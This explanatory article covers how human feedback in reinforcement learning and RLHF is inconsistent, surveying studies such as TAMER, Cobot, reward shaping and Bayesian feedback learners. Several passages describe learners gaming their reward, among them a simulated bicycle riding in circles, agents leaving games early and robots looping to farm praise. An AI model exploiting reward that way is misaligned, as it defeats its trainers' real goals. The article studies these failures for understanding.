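# Why people's reward signals are inconsistent, and how they mislead the systems that learn from them

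## Learning from a person's approval and disapproval

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces these numbers. In a video game, for example, the reward can be the score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the signal comes from people, who watch what the system does and show approval or disapproval by pressing a button, moving a slider or picking the better of two answers. Companies train ChatGPT and similar chatbots partly this way.

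People's approval of the same behaviour can change over time. Someone may praise a behaviour in the first week and scold it in the fourth because they have come to expect more. A system that treats every judgement as a measurement on one fixed scale can then draw the wrong conclusion about what the person wants. How serious this is depends on how one interprets the judgement, and researchers have interpreted it in quite different ways.

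The *trainer* here is the person who gives feedback, whether a teacher, a paid annotator or a user of a finished product. The *learner* is the system whose behaviour the feedback should change. Most of these signals are *evaluative feedback*, which indicates how good some behaviour was without showing what to do instead. *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2021) distinguishes feedback, which concerns past actions, from guidance, which concerns future actions.

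### Why people supply the reward

A few lines of code can determine who won a game of chess, but it is much harder to write code that determines whether a robot has cleaned a table properly or scrambled an egg. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses these two robot tasks to argue for learning from people. The reward for such a task would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to construct one. A designer could settle for a simple rule that roughly captures the task, but the robot will then often satisfy the rule without doing what the designer wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes learners that gathered intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and others that left a game early to avoid losing points. Such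 failures are harmless in a game but can cause harm in a care robot or a self-driving car.

A trainer can sometimes demonstrate a task instead of judging attempts at it, but people cannot easily steer a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own through a backflip. They can still recognise a good backflip, and Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do one from about an hour of human judgements. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the trainer to a sports coach, who typically cannot perform at the athlete's level but whose comments still help. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer a machine to adopt.

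Judging behaviour takes less effort than demonstrating it, but a learner may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and no one can watch all of it. The usual solution is a *reward model*, a second model that learns from a sample of human judgements to predict how a person would judge new behaviour. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people judged less than 1% of the learner's interactions with its environment, and the reward model predicted judgements for the rest. Any inconsistency in the sample passes into the reward model and through it affects behaviour that no person saw.

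Human judgement is now only one part of how developers train language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; latest version November 2026) divides the later stages of training into three methods. Instruction tuning teaches a model the format of questions and answers. Preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF, adjusts style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards covers tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. A trainer's changing expectations cannot affect the reward when a program checks a sum, so inconsistent rewards are mainly a problem for qualities that only a person can judge.

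### A dog, a garden and some definitions

A dog's owner wants it to come into the house from the garden. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar example to explain its study of teaching. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), people trained a virtual dog that behaved badly, passably or well. In the version here, the dog stands at the garden gate and has three ways home. Trampling through the flowerbeds is worth 0 to the owner, a safe detour is worth 6, and the shortest safe route is worth 10. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

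A *state* is the situation in which the learner has to choose, such as standing at the gate. An *action* is something it can do there, such as setting off on the detour. We can also divide the walk into single steps, so that each position on the lawn is a state and each step is an action. The learner's *policy*, written π, gives the probability π(s, a) that it takes action a in state s. If a dog at the gate tramples the flowerbeds nine days out of ten and takes the detour on the tenth, its policy gives trampling a probability of 0.9 and the detour 0.1. The *target policy* is the one the owner wants the dog to follow, which is to take the shortest safe route every time.

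A *reward function* is a fixed rule that assigns a number to each action in each state, for instance 10 for the step through the door and 0 for every other step on the path. Zhang and colleagues point out that standard algorithms can look for a best policy because the reward function is stationary, meaning that the same action in the same state always earns the same number.

The learner tries to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

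G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, ten points that arrive five steps later are worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. So if the shortest route to the door is worth 10, a detour that takes five steps longer is worth roughly 6, as in the example. At γ = 0, the learner considers only the next reward, so the door doesn't affect the dog's choices until the dog is one step away from it.

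Two further quantities describe how good things look from a given state. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return the learner can expect if it takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. For the detour, Q is 6. The *state value* V(s) is the return it can expect if it follows its policy from the start, which makes it the average of the action values, each weighted by how often the policy picks that action:

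V(s) = Σ π(s, a) Q(s, a), summed over the actions a.

If the dog tramples the flowerbeds half the time and takes the detour the other half, V at the gate is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3. The difference between the two quantities is the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the learner's current policy would achieve on average in the same state. For this dog, the detour has an advantage of +3, the shortest route +7 and trampling −3. These advantages change whenever the dog's habits change, even though the three action values stay the same.

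The owner now judges each walk against a standard, b, set by the dog's recent behaviour. While the dog tramples the flowerbeds every day, b is 0, and a first detour earns praise of 6 − 0 = +6. Once the dog takes the shortest route every day, b is 10, and the same detour earns a scolding of 6 − 10 = −4.

The detour is worth 6 on both occasions. Researchers call this kind of feedback *policy-dependent*, because its sign or size depends on how the learner has been behaving as well as on the action. The feedback is also *non-stationary* for the learner, because the same behaviour earns different numbers at different times.

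### Ratings and comparisons

A *rating* judges one attempt by itself, such as with a score out of ten or a thumbs-up. A *comparison* judges which of two attempts, seen together, is better. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) call these absolute and relative feedback. They admit that the border is not sharp, because when a person watches one attempt after another, one could regard every rating as relative to the attempts before it. They use "relative" only when the person sees attempts explicitly set against each other. A rating in a sequence may therefore involve a hidden comparison, and the data do not record what the attempt was compared with.

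*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) makes this difference precise with a simple model of Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor reads answers from two anonymous language models and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". In the model, the voter perceives the quality of each answer and has a threshold for what is acceptable. If neither answer reaches it, the voter rejects both; otherwise the voter picks the better one. A vote of "both are bad" is therefore a rating, even though two answers are on the screen, because the voter is judging each answer against the threshold.

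Similarly, in the garden example, an owner with a threshold of 5 accepts the detour, while an owner whose threshold has risen to 8 rejects it. Both would still say the detour is better than trampling the flowerbeds if asked to compare them.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

Suppose the records show that someone praised a detour in March and criticized the same detour in June. This could have several different causes, which need different remedies.

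It may be *random error*: the trainer looked away or hit the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which implies that even the most obvious comparison goes wrong about one time in twenty. Errors of this kind wash out as judgements accumulate. Zhang and colleagues describe a method, Advise, that shows how quickly. If a trainer labels actions correctly with probability C, and an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is good is

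C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

If a trainer is correct 80% of the time, an action with two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones has a 0.94 probability of being right, and an action with four more has a probability above 0.99.

The praise and the scolding may also come from different people, in which case the inconsistency is *disagreement*. In an example from Metz and colleagues, one member of a household wants a book on one shelf and another wants it on a different shelf, and neither has made a mistake. Some disagreement arises because people interpret the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators who rate how "helpful" a reply is may have in mind how informative it is, or how emotionally supportive. Averaging their ratings may produce a number that describes none of them. Disagreement can also look like a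 change of opinion over time. If enthusiasts rate a product in its first months and sceptics rate it later, the average rating falls although nobody has changed their mind.

A *moving standard* is a change within one person. In June the owner pays as much attention as in March and has the same goal for the dog, but compares the detour with something different. Detecting this requires following the same person's judgements of the same behaviour over time, as Chen and colleagues did when they found that individual voters grew harsher towards language models that had not changed. Their case also shows that a standard can rise because other systems improve, even if the learner does not, much as an owner might grow stricter after meeting a neighbour's better-behaved dog. Policy-dependent feedback is therefore only one form of moving standard.

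More data reduces random error, but it does not correct for a moving standard. If the owner labels the detour "right" twenty times in spring and "wrong" twenty times in summer, Δ in the formula above is zero and the probability is 0.5, as if the owner had never given any feedback. Yet the labels showed that the detour is better than trampling the flowerbeds and worse than taking the shortest route. The learner lost that information because it assumed that the owner applied the same standard every time.

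Finally, the person may have *no settled preference*, as when the owner has never thought about detours and answers only because somebody asked. This possibility is more basic than the others, since a person with a moving standard can still tell better from worse. What follows is mainly about the moving standard, and the other three matter chiefly because they are easy to confuse with it.

### What a scolding could mean

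How a learner should treat the −4 that the owner gives for the detour in June depends on what the number stands for. There are four main views.

- Feedback is a *reward*, a quantity that the learner should collect as much of as possible over time, so the detour has simply become costly.
- Feedback is a *message about the right action*, from which the learner should infer the trainer's target policy, so the scolding means that the detour is not part of it.
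- Feedback is a *comment on improvement*, close to the advantage, so the scolding means that the detour is worse than what the dog now usually does.
- Feedback is a *choice between two attempts*, from which the learner should work out a reward function that would explain the trainer's choices, so a lone scolding has to wait until someone says what the detour lost to.

The views differ on how much harm a moving standard does. A trainer who grades on improvement will confuse a learner that adds up rewards, but a learner that treats feedback as a comment on improvement can use the same signals. Which view fits best also depends on whether, and how much, trainers' standards really move, and on whether a stable preference lies behind their ratings at all. This matters in practice for language models because developers may train a single reward model on ratings from different months, and a thumbs-up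 may not mean the same thing in the last month as it did in the first.

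## Feedback as a reward to be maximised

The simplest way to use a trainer's feedback is to give it to the learner in place of a programmed reward. The learner then adds up the owner's +6 and −4 like points in a game. The designer only has to add two buttons, and can use all the existing reinforcement learning methods unchanged, including those for estimating action values, planning ahead and crediting earlier steps for a late reward.

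This approach could also save the trainer a lot of work. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, explain that if the discount factor γ is near 1, a person might reward only arrival at the goal and leave the route to the learner. The learner could then find a better route than the trainer knows, or a new one if the old one were blocked. At γ = 0, the learner can do neither. The trainer has to give feedback on every kind of step, and the learner picks up habits without any information about their purpose.

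### Cobot and the prosthetic arm

Cobot was one of the first systems to learn from human rewards. It was a software character in LambdaMOO, a text-based world where people chatted in virtual rooms. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes how it chose one of nine actions every few minutes, such as proposing a topic, introducing two users, starting a word game, or keeping quiet. Anyone could type a command to reward or punish it, and a hug or a spank counted as a weaker signal of the same kind. Because users wanted different things, Cobot learned a separate policy for each of them and combined the policies of whoever was in the room.

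Over five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and 254 users rewarded or punished 3,171 of them. Most users gave too little feedback to teach it much, but a few gave more. One user reacted to 594 actions and clearly liked roll calls, and Cobot learned to choose them for that user 99% of the time. Another reacted to only 69 actions and preferred remarks about the mood of the room. Cobot learned to choose such remarks for this user 38% of the time, compared with 11% if it had chosen at random.

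Yet the average reward that Cobot received went down, both across all users and for these two. By the usual measure of reinforcement learning it was getting worse, although its behaviour was moving towards what its most dedicated trainers wanted. Isbell and colleagues attribute the decline to people growing bored with actions they had enjoyed at first, and to satisfied people no longer reacting. They found the boredom hard to measure, but both dedicated users gave less and less feedback as Cobot's policies came to match their preferences. When feedback is treated as reward, this silence lowers the total even though the trainer is satisfied.

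*Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues, 2011) applied the same idea to a simulated prosthetic arm. The controller learned to turn electrical signals from muscles into useful movements, using occasional human feedback and no detailed knowledge of the task.

Both systems worked, but neither gave much weight to distant rewards. When a programmer writes the reward function, γ is rarely below 0.9. Knox and Stone learned from Isbell that Cobot's γ was 0.7, so a reward ten actions away counted for less than 3% of its full value. The prosthetic arm had a γ of 0.99, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13%. Every earlier system that Knox and Stone surveyed was similarly shortsighted, and nobody had pointed this out.

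### TAMER: predicting the next reaction

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had themselves gone furthest in this direction. Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), sets γ to 0. The learner builds a model of the trainer's reactions and always takes the action that should please the trainer most right now. It describes each possible action by a list of numbers, called features, and predicts the reaction as a weighted sum of them. In outline, it works like this:

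1. All the weights start at zero, so the model predicts no reaction to anything.
2. At each time step the learner adds up the feedback, h, that has arrived since the previous step.
3. If h is not zero, the learner subtracts its prediction from h to get the error. It then changes each weight by the error times the feature times a small constant, the step size.
4. If h is zero, the learner leaves the weights alone, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied and have stopped.
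5. The learner observes the new state, predicts the reaction to each available action, takes the action with the highest prediction, and returns to step 2.

Step 4 avoids the trouble that Cobot's trainers caused when they fell silent. Step 5 leaves out the deliberate experimentation that reinforcement learning normally needs. If the learner keeps doing something wrong, the trainer keeps punishing it until the prediction for that action drops below the prediction for another, and the learner tries that one instead.

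People take time to react, so in a fast task a trainer's key press may be a response to something several steps earlier. TAMER divides the credit among recent steps according to the probability that the trainer was reacting to each. For a car that acted about every 0.15 seconds, Knox and Stone assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. A step that falls entirely within that 0.4-second range therefore gets 0.15/0.4, or about 38%, of the credit.

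The argument for having the learner look only one step ahead is that the trainer has already considered the later consequences. An owner who praises the dog's first step onto the safe path does so because the path leads to the door. If the praise already takes the rest of the walk into account, adding up future praise counts the same benefit again at every step. Knox and Stone therefore treat each reaction as a direct label on recent behaviour, which gives the learner an ordinary prediction problem.

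The method worked quickly. Nine people trained learners to play Tetris, a game of fitting falling blocks into rows. By the third game these learners cleared about 66 rows on average, when most rival methods had learned nothing. Some rival methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of rows, but only after thousands of games. Nineteen people trained learners on mountain car, a task in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to build enough momentum to reach the top of one. Over twenty attempts these learners took fewer steps in total than a standard algorithm that received a programmed reward. The four trainers without a background in computer science did at least as well as the other fifteen.

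Knox and Stone also suspected that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves. They had not tested this, but they recommended a model that can follow a changing target, which gradual updates allow to some extent. Suppose TAMER's prediction for the dog's detour has settled at +6 and the step size is 0.2. When the owner starts to respond with −4, the prediction falls to 4, 2.4, 1.1 and 0.1, and turns negative at the fifth scolding. But following the latest reaction is not always an advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues later watched a robot trained with TAMER unlearn what its trainer had taught it.

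### Paying for progress

Animal trainers reward successively better approximations to the behaviour they want, a technique called *shaping*, and people train machines in much the same way. Shaping helps a learner that might otherwise never reach the goal by chance. But it can also make the goal unattractive to a learner that adds up rewards over a long future.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm published the standard example in 1998. They wanted a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal, so they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. According to their account, quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the bicycle rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. On each lap it earned reward on the half that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

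The same thing can happen in the garden. Suppose the dog is three steps from the house. The owner gives +1 for each of the first two steps towards it, 10 for going in, and 0 for any step back. Once the dog is inside, the walk ends and there is nothing more to earn. Going straight in is worth

1 + γ + 10γ².

The dog could also step forward, step back, and repeat this forever. It then earns 1 on every other step, which is worth

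1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − γ²).

| Discount factor | Going in | Pacing back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 4 | about 1.3 |
| γ = 0.99 | about 11.8 | about 50 |

A shortsighted dog goes in, while a farsighted one paces the lawn, with the switch at a γ of about 0.95. At 0.99, a reward of about 50 for going in would still outweigh the pacing, but at γ = 1 the total reward for pacing is unlimited, so no finite reward for going in is enough. Such a loop is called a *reward cycle*, or in Knox and Stone's terms a positive circuit. Every +1 rewarded a step in the right direction, so the owner made no careless mistakes. The problem arises because the dog maximises its total reward, whereas the owner meant each +1 as encouragement.

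### Payments that cancel

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to pay for progress safely. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which says roughly how promising that state is. Whenever the learner moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward, the payment

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A step to a more promising state usually adds to the reward, and a step to a less promising one subtracts from it. Klassen proves in full that these adjustments never change which policies are best.

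To see why, add up the payments along a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one as usual:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as do all the later terms except the last. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the walk goes on indefinitely, γⁿΦ(sₙ) tends to zero. If the walk ends, the designer can set the potential of the final state to zero, with the same effect. The added rewards then total −Φ(s₀) whatever the learner does. Every action available in a state loses the same amount, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change.

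For the dog, we can set the potential to 0 at three steps from the house, 1 at two steps, 2 at one step, and 0 inside. At γ = 0.99, the first step forward gives a reward of 0.99. The step back gives a penalty of 1, which is discounted to 0.99 because it comes one step later. The two cancel, so pacing gives a total reward of zero however long it lasts. Going in gives a total of 10 × 0.99², or about 9.8, because a penalty on the last step cancels the rewards the dog received on the lawn.

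*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares such rewards to a conservative field in physics, such as gravity. A hiker who returns to the starting point has gone down exactly as far as up, whatever the route. In the original garden example, the owner rewards the dog for each climb but never penalises it for the descent.

Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner receiving potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potentials added to its initial action values. The potentials therefore act as a first guess about which states are good. Experience can correct a poor guess, but it still slows the learner down. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that designers need knowledge of the task to choose a good potential, and proposes using the learner's current estimate of each state's value instead.

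People seem unlikely to give feedback that meets this condition without help. They would have to penalise every retreat by as much as they had rewarded the matching advance, adjusted for discounting, and take back the total at the end. Someone who praises a step forward but says nothing about a step back violates the condition, though this seems a natural way to encourage anyone.

### More praise than blame

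How often trainers create reward cycles depends partly on how generous they are, and most are generous. Knox and Stone looked back at 46 people who had trained TAMER learners, 27 of them on Tetris and 19 on mountain car. All but one gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the exception gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose learners could not clear ten rows a game gave more positive than negative reward.

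Knox and Stone also cite a 2008 study in which Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had 18 people teach a learner in a virtual kitchen. Overall, 69.8% of the participants' rewards were positive. In the first quarter of training, when the learner was generally at its worst, 16 of the 18 gave more positive rewards than negative ones.

Some of this praise may have been meant to guide future behaviour rather than judge past behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) set out to test whether human reward is compatible with the kind that reinforcement learning is designed for. In *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, they report that people also used the reward signal to guide what the learner did next, and changed how they taught as they came to understand the learner. A reward-maximising learner cannot distinguish this guidance from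 a reward for what it has already done.

Generosity matters because a learner can repeat many behaviours indefinitely. A loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step is worth 50 at γ = 0.99, as the dog's pacing was. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, were the first to combine these two observations, and predicted that learners with a high discount factor would avoid the goal their trainers were trying to teach.

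Knox and Stone's first test used the recorded feedback of the 19 mountain-car trainers. They fitted a reward model to each person's feedback, froze it, and let a reinforcement learning algorithm maximise its predictions at fifteen discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. Each learner had 4,000 attempts at the hill, with a limit of 400 steps per attempt. At γ = 1, the car never reached the top in the last 500 attempts with any of the 19 models. At γ = 0.99, the same happened with 18 of them. Every model predicted more human reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so the algorithm did what it was built to do. Knox and Stone watched five of the learners at γ = 1, and all five were driving in loops.

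The trainers in this test had been teaching a learner with γ = 0, and might have given different feedback to one that planned ahead. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, recruiting people online to train a simulated robot live, with its discount factor set to one of five values. The robot moved through a grid of 30 squares towards some water, 19 steps away by the shortest path. After each reaction it updated a TAMER model of the trainer, then planned across the whole grid using that model as its reward function. A session ended when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

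Forty-two trainers gave usable data, and fewer of them succeeded as the discount factor rose. Full success was significantly less common at γ = 1 than at γ = 0 (p = 0.0006). Results at γ = 0.9 were also significantly worse than at γ = 0, but those at γ = 0.7 were not. The reward models of 35 trainers (83%) contained at least one reward cycle.

The trainers did adapt. At γ = 0 all of them gave mostly praise, while at 0.99 and above most gave mostly punishment. One person who trained a robot at γ = 0.9 complained that only the punishment key had any effect. Knox and Stone had assigned people to discount factors at random, so the difference must come from how the robots behaved. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that feedback reveals a fixed reward function for the task. But half of the people who gave mostly punishment still created a reward cycle. Ho and colleagues found that people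 go on creating such cycles even when the learner exploits them.

### Letting the task continue

Making every reward negative would push the learner to finish quickly. Knox and Stone reject this because it works only if every ending is a good one. A robot that loses points at each step will learn to end the task as soon as it can, even by falling into a pit.

Their remedy is to remove the ending. When the learner reaches the goal, it returns to the start, so the rewards of the next round count towards the value of finishing this one. If the owner carries the dog back to its starting point each time it goes in, then at γ = 0.99 walking in repeatedly is worth 11.8 / (1 − 0.99³), or about 397, against 50 for pacing. Generous rewards now do little harm, because adding the same bonus c to every reward raises the value of every policy by c / (1 − γ) and leaves the best policy unchanged. When the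 task has an ending, the same bonus favours whichever policy takes longest to reach it.

Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment with this one change and 107 usable trainers. Success no longer fell as γ rose, except at γ = 1, which does not suit endless tasks. The rate of full success was highest at γ = 0.99. According to Knox and Stone, this was the first time anyone had successfully trained a farsighted learner on live human reward.

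They also checked whether these robots had learned something about the goal or only a route. They started each successfully trained robot from each of ten squares off the best path. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 robots reached the water from all ten, although some may have visited those squares during training. When the best path was then blocked, nine of the 19 robots trained at γ = 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. This is the best evidence that planning ahead on human reward can deliver what its supporters hope for.

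However, it depended on the task being small enough for the robot to recalculate the value of every square about forty times per step. In larger tasks, a learner has to concentrate on situations near its present one. When Knox and Stone restricted the robot in this way, still at γ = 0.99 and with no ending, it took an average of 272 steps to reach the water for the first time, up from 93. They suspect that generosity was again the cause. The trainer had praised the robot in places it had visited, while places it had never seen kept their starting value of zero, so it stayed where it was. The trainer could not correct this by praising the squares near the water, because the robot never went there.

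In mountain car, removing the ending helped at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, by up to 153 steps per attempt. Performance was still especially poor above 0.9, so Knox and Stone recommended shortsighted learning for practical applications and left farsighted learning to further research.

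## Feedback as a message about the right action

A dog that paces the lawn to earn more praise is treating the praise as a reward to collect. Its owner probably meant something closer to "yes, that's the way". If feedback is a message of this kind, the learner should use it to work out which behaviour the trainer has in mind, and further praise is of no use once the learner is sure.

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that people often learn from each other by treating feedback as information about the right action. In one example, a mentor praises Allen for writing short, clear sentences, which Allen does not care for at first. After graduation, the mentor no longer reads Allen's work, but Allen goes on writing short sentences. A learner that only collected rewards would have stopped when the praise stopped, but someone who took the praise as information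 about good writing has a reason to continue.

### Inferring the target policy

In their 2019 study of teaching, Ho and colleagues turned this idea into a learner that uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities in the light of evidence. The learner considers many possible target policies, and after each reaction from the trainer it recalculates how probable each of them is:

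P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × ∏ P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*).

Here π* is a candidate for the target policy, and P(π*) is its probability before any feedback. The product ∏ runs over all the trainer's reactions so far. Each factor is the likelihood that the trainer would give feedback f for action a in state s if π* were the target. The sign ∝ means the learner rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Feedback runs from −1 to +1. The likelihood is 1/(1 + e^(−2f)) if the action is the one π* recommends, and 1/(1 + e^(2f)) if it is not:

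| Feedback | Action correct under π* | Action wrong under π* |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0 (silence) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

In the earlier example, the dog started three steps from the house, and its owner gave +1 for each step forward on the lawn and nothing for a step back. Suppose the dog considers only two policies. Under "walk in", it should step forward from every position. Under "pace", it should step forward from the first position and back from the second. The dog gives each policy a starting probability of 0.5.

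1. The dog steps forward from the first position and the owner gives +1. This step is correct under both policies, so the dog multiplies both probabilities by 0.88. After rescaling, they are still 0.5 each.
2. The dog steps forward from the second position and the owner gives +1 again. This step is correct under "walk in" and wrong under "pace". The results are 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 and 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06. Dividing both by their sum, 0.5, gives 0.88 for "walk in" and 0.12 for "pace".

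A second +1 for the same step raises "walk in" to 0.98. If the dog steps back and the owner stays silent, both factors are 0.5 and nothing changes. The dog could pace all afternoon, earning praise for every first step, without becoming more inclined to pace. The owner's feedback still contains a reward cycle, but this learner has no reason to exploit it.

On this view, a treat is also stronger evidence than a kind word that the action was correct, but it does not make the action more valuable.

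### How people train a virtual dog

Ho and colleagues then tested which kind of learner people's feedback suits. In a virtual garden of nine tiles, a dog had to take four steps along a path from one corner to the house in the opposite corner, staying off four garden tiles.

In Experiment 1a, 39 people watched 24 different dogs make one move each, together covering every possible move. They responded to each move on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. Afterwards they judged whether a dog would prefer various mixtures of punishment and reward to nothing. For example, 32 of them thought a dog would accept two scoldings to get three praises. These answers made it possible to look for reward cycles without assuming how much a scolding hurts or how far ahead a dog looks.

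Of the 39 people, 36 had created at least one reward cycle, according to their own judgement of what the dog would prefer. The largest loop followed the path for three steps, then cut through the garden back to the start. The dog received +1.20 on average for completing it, although two of its six steps broke the rules.

Fifteen people praised correct moves and punished wrong ones, much as the Bayesian learner's model predicts. Another 16 praised any move onto a permitted tile, even when the dog was walking away from the house. Most of these 16 had mentioned the house when describing the task, so they had not simply misunderstood it. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first, or assumed that the dog could tell path from garden. The remaining eight followed neither pattern.

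The exact split depends on how participants are sorted. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier report on the same data by Ho, Littman and colleagues, used a different measure of similarity and found two groups of 17. It also noted that only one participant gave feedback that would suit a reward-maximising learner.

The second style also causes problems for the Bayesian learner. If the owner praises steps forward and steps back equally, the evidence for "walk in" and "pace" cancels out. Treating praise as a message therefore works only if the learner has a roughly correct model of what the trainer means by it.

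In Experiment 1b, Ho and colleagues tested whether people give feedback differently when its labels suggest incentives rather than messages. They gave 40 people a scale of shock, tap, rub and biscuit, which might seem like incentives, and another 40 a scale with two strengths of scolding and two of praise, which might seem like messages. In the first group 36 people created a reward cycle, and in the second 35 did, so the labels made no detectable difference.

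### Did the teachers adapt?

No single dog in Experiment 1 could have exploited the loops, because each made only one move. In Experiment 2a, 37 people trained one dog for eight simulated days. Unknown to them, its behaviour followed a script: it improved, performed perfectly on days 6 and 7, and walked the six-step loop on day 8. People still gave the loop an average reward of +0.67. In Experiment 2b, with 41 new people, the dog performed perfectly for seven days before walking the loop. These people gave it +0.19, not significantly different from zero.

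People had gradually reduced their praise for correct steps along the path, but it still averaged 0.43 on the day of the loop. Ho and colleagues take the continuing praise as evidence that it was a message, since someone managing incentives could easily have cut it further. However, their model does not explain the decline, because the steps were as correct on day 11 as on day 5.

In Experiment 3, the learners responded to the feedback. Three versions of the experiment, with 180 people each, compared two Bayesian learners with four reward-maximisers. One version removed the learners' random exploration, and another replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet. Simulated teachers who used carefully chosen incentives could train all six learners, so the task was possible. People taught every type to stay on the path, but had much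 more success getting the Bayesian learners to complete the task. The reward-maximisers often went back and forth to collect more praise.

Reducing praise for steps along the path would have helped when training reward-maximisers, but the teachers did not reduce it more for them than for other learners in any of the three versions. In the first version, they even gave slightly more of this praise to the learners that planned ahead, which were better at exploiting it.

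This is compatible with Knox and Stone's finding that people who trained farsighted robots gave mostly punishment, because the two studies measured different things. Knox and Stone looked at the overall balance of praise and punishment, which shifts toward punishment if a robot misbehaves more. A teacher can punish the extra mistakes and still give too much reward for each correct step.

The experiments give better evidence about which learner suits human feedback than about what people intend by it. Someone who meant to motivate the dog could create a reward cycle by accident, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that even people who understand reinforcement learning often do. They also concede that the message depends partly on praise being pleasant, since hardly anyone would use a shock to mean "correct". For a designer, though, it matters more that people did not have to learn how to set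 incentives before they could train a learner that interpreted their feedback.

### Advise: labels for actions

Two algorithms put this view to work. Advise, by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, is the method described earlier for weighing labels that are accurate with probability C. Δ is again an action's count of "right" labels minus "wrong" ones. If only one action in a state can be right, the labels on the other actions matter too, and the probability that it is action a is proportional to

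C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions).

At C = 0.8, each additional net "right" label makes an action four times as likely relative to the others. If the only options are the shortest route and the detour, with net counts of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

Advise can also learn from a programmed reward. It estimates from its own experience how likely each action is to be best, multiplies this by the probability from the labels, and rescales the products so they add up to 1. This means nobody has to decide how many points of reward a "right" label is worth. Suppose the probabilities for the shortest route and the detour are 0.3 and 0.7 from experience, and 0.8 and 0.2 from the labels. The products are 0.24 and 0.14, so the combined probabilities are about 0.63 and 0.37.

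Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with simulated teachers on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. When every label was correct, Advise learned faster than three methods that first converted labels into rewards. When only 55% of labels were correct, Advise did about as well in Pac-Man as a learner with no teacher, while the other three methods did worse than that learner. But one of those methods beat Advise in Pac-Man when the teacher labelled half the actions and was right 80% of the time.

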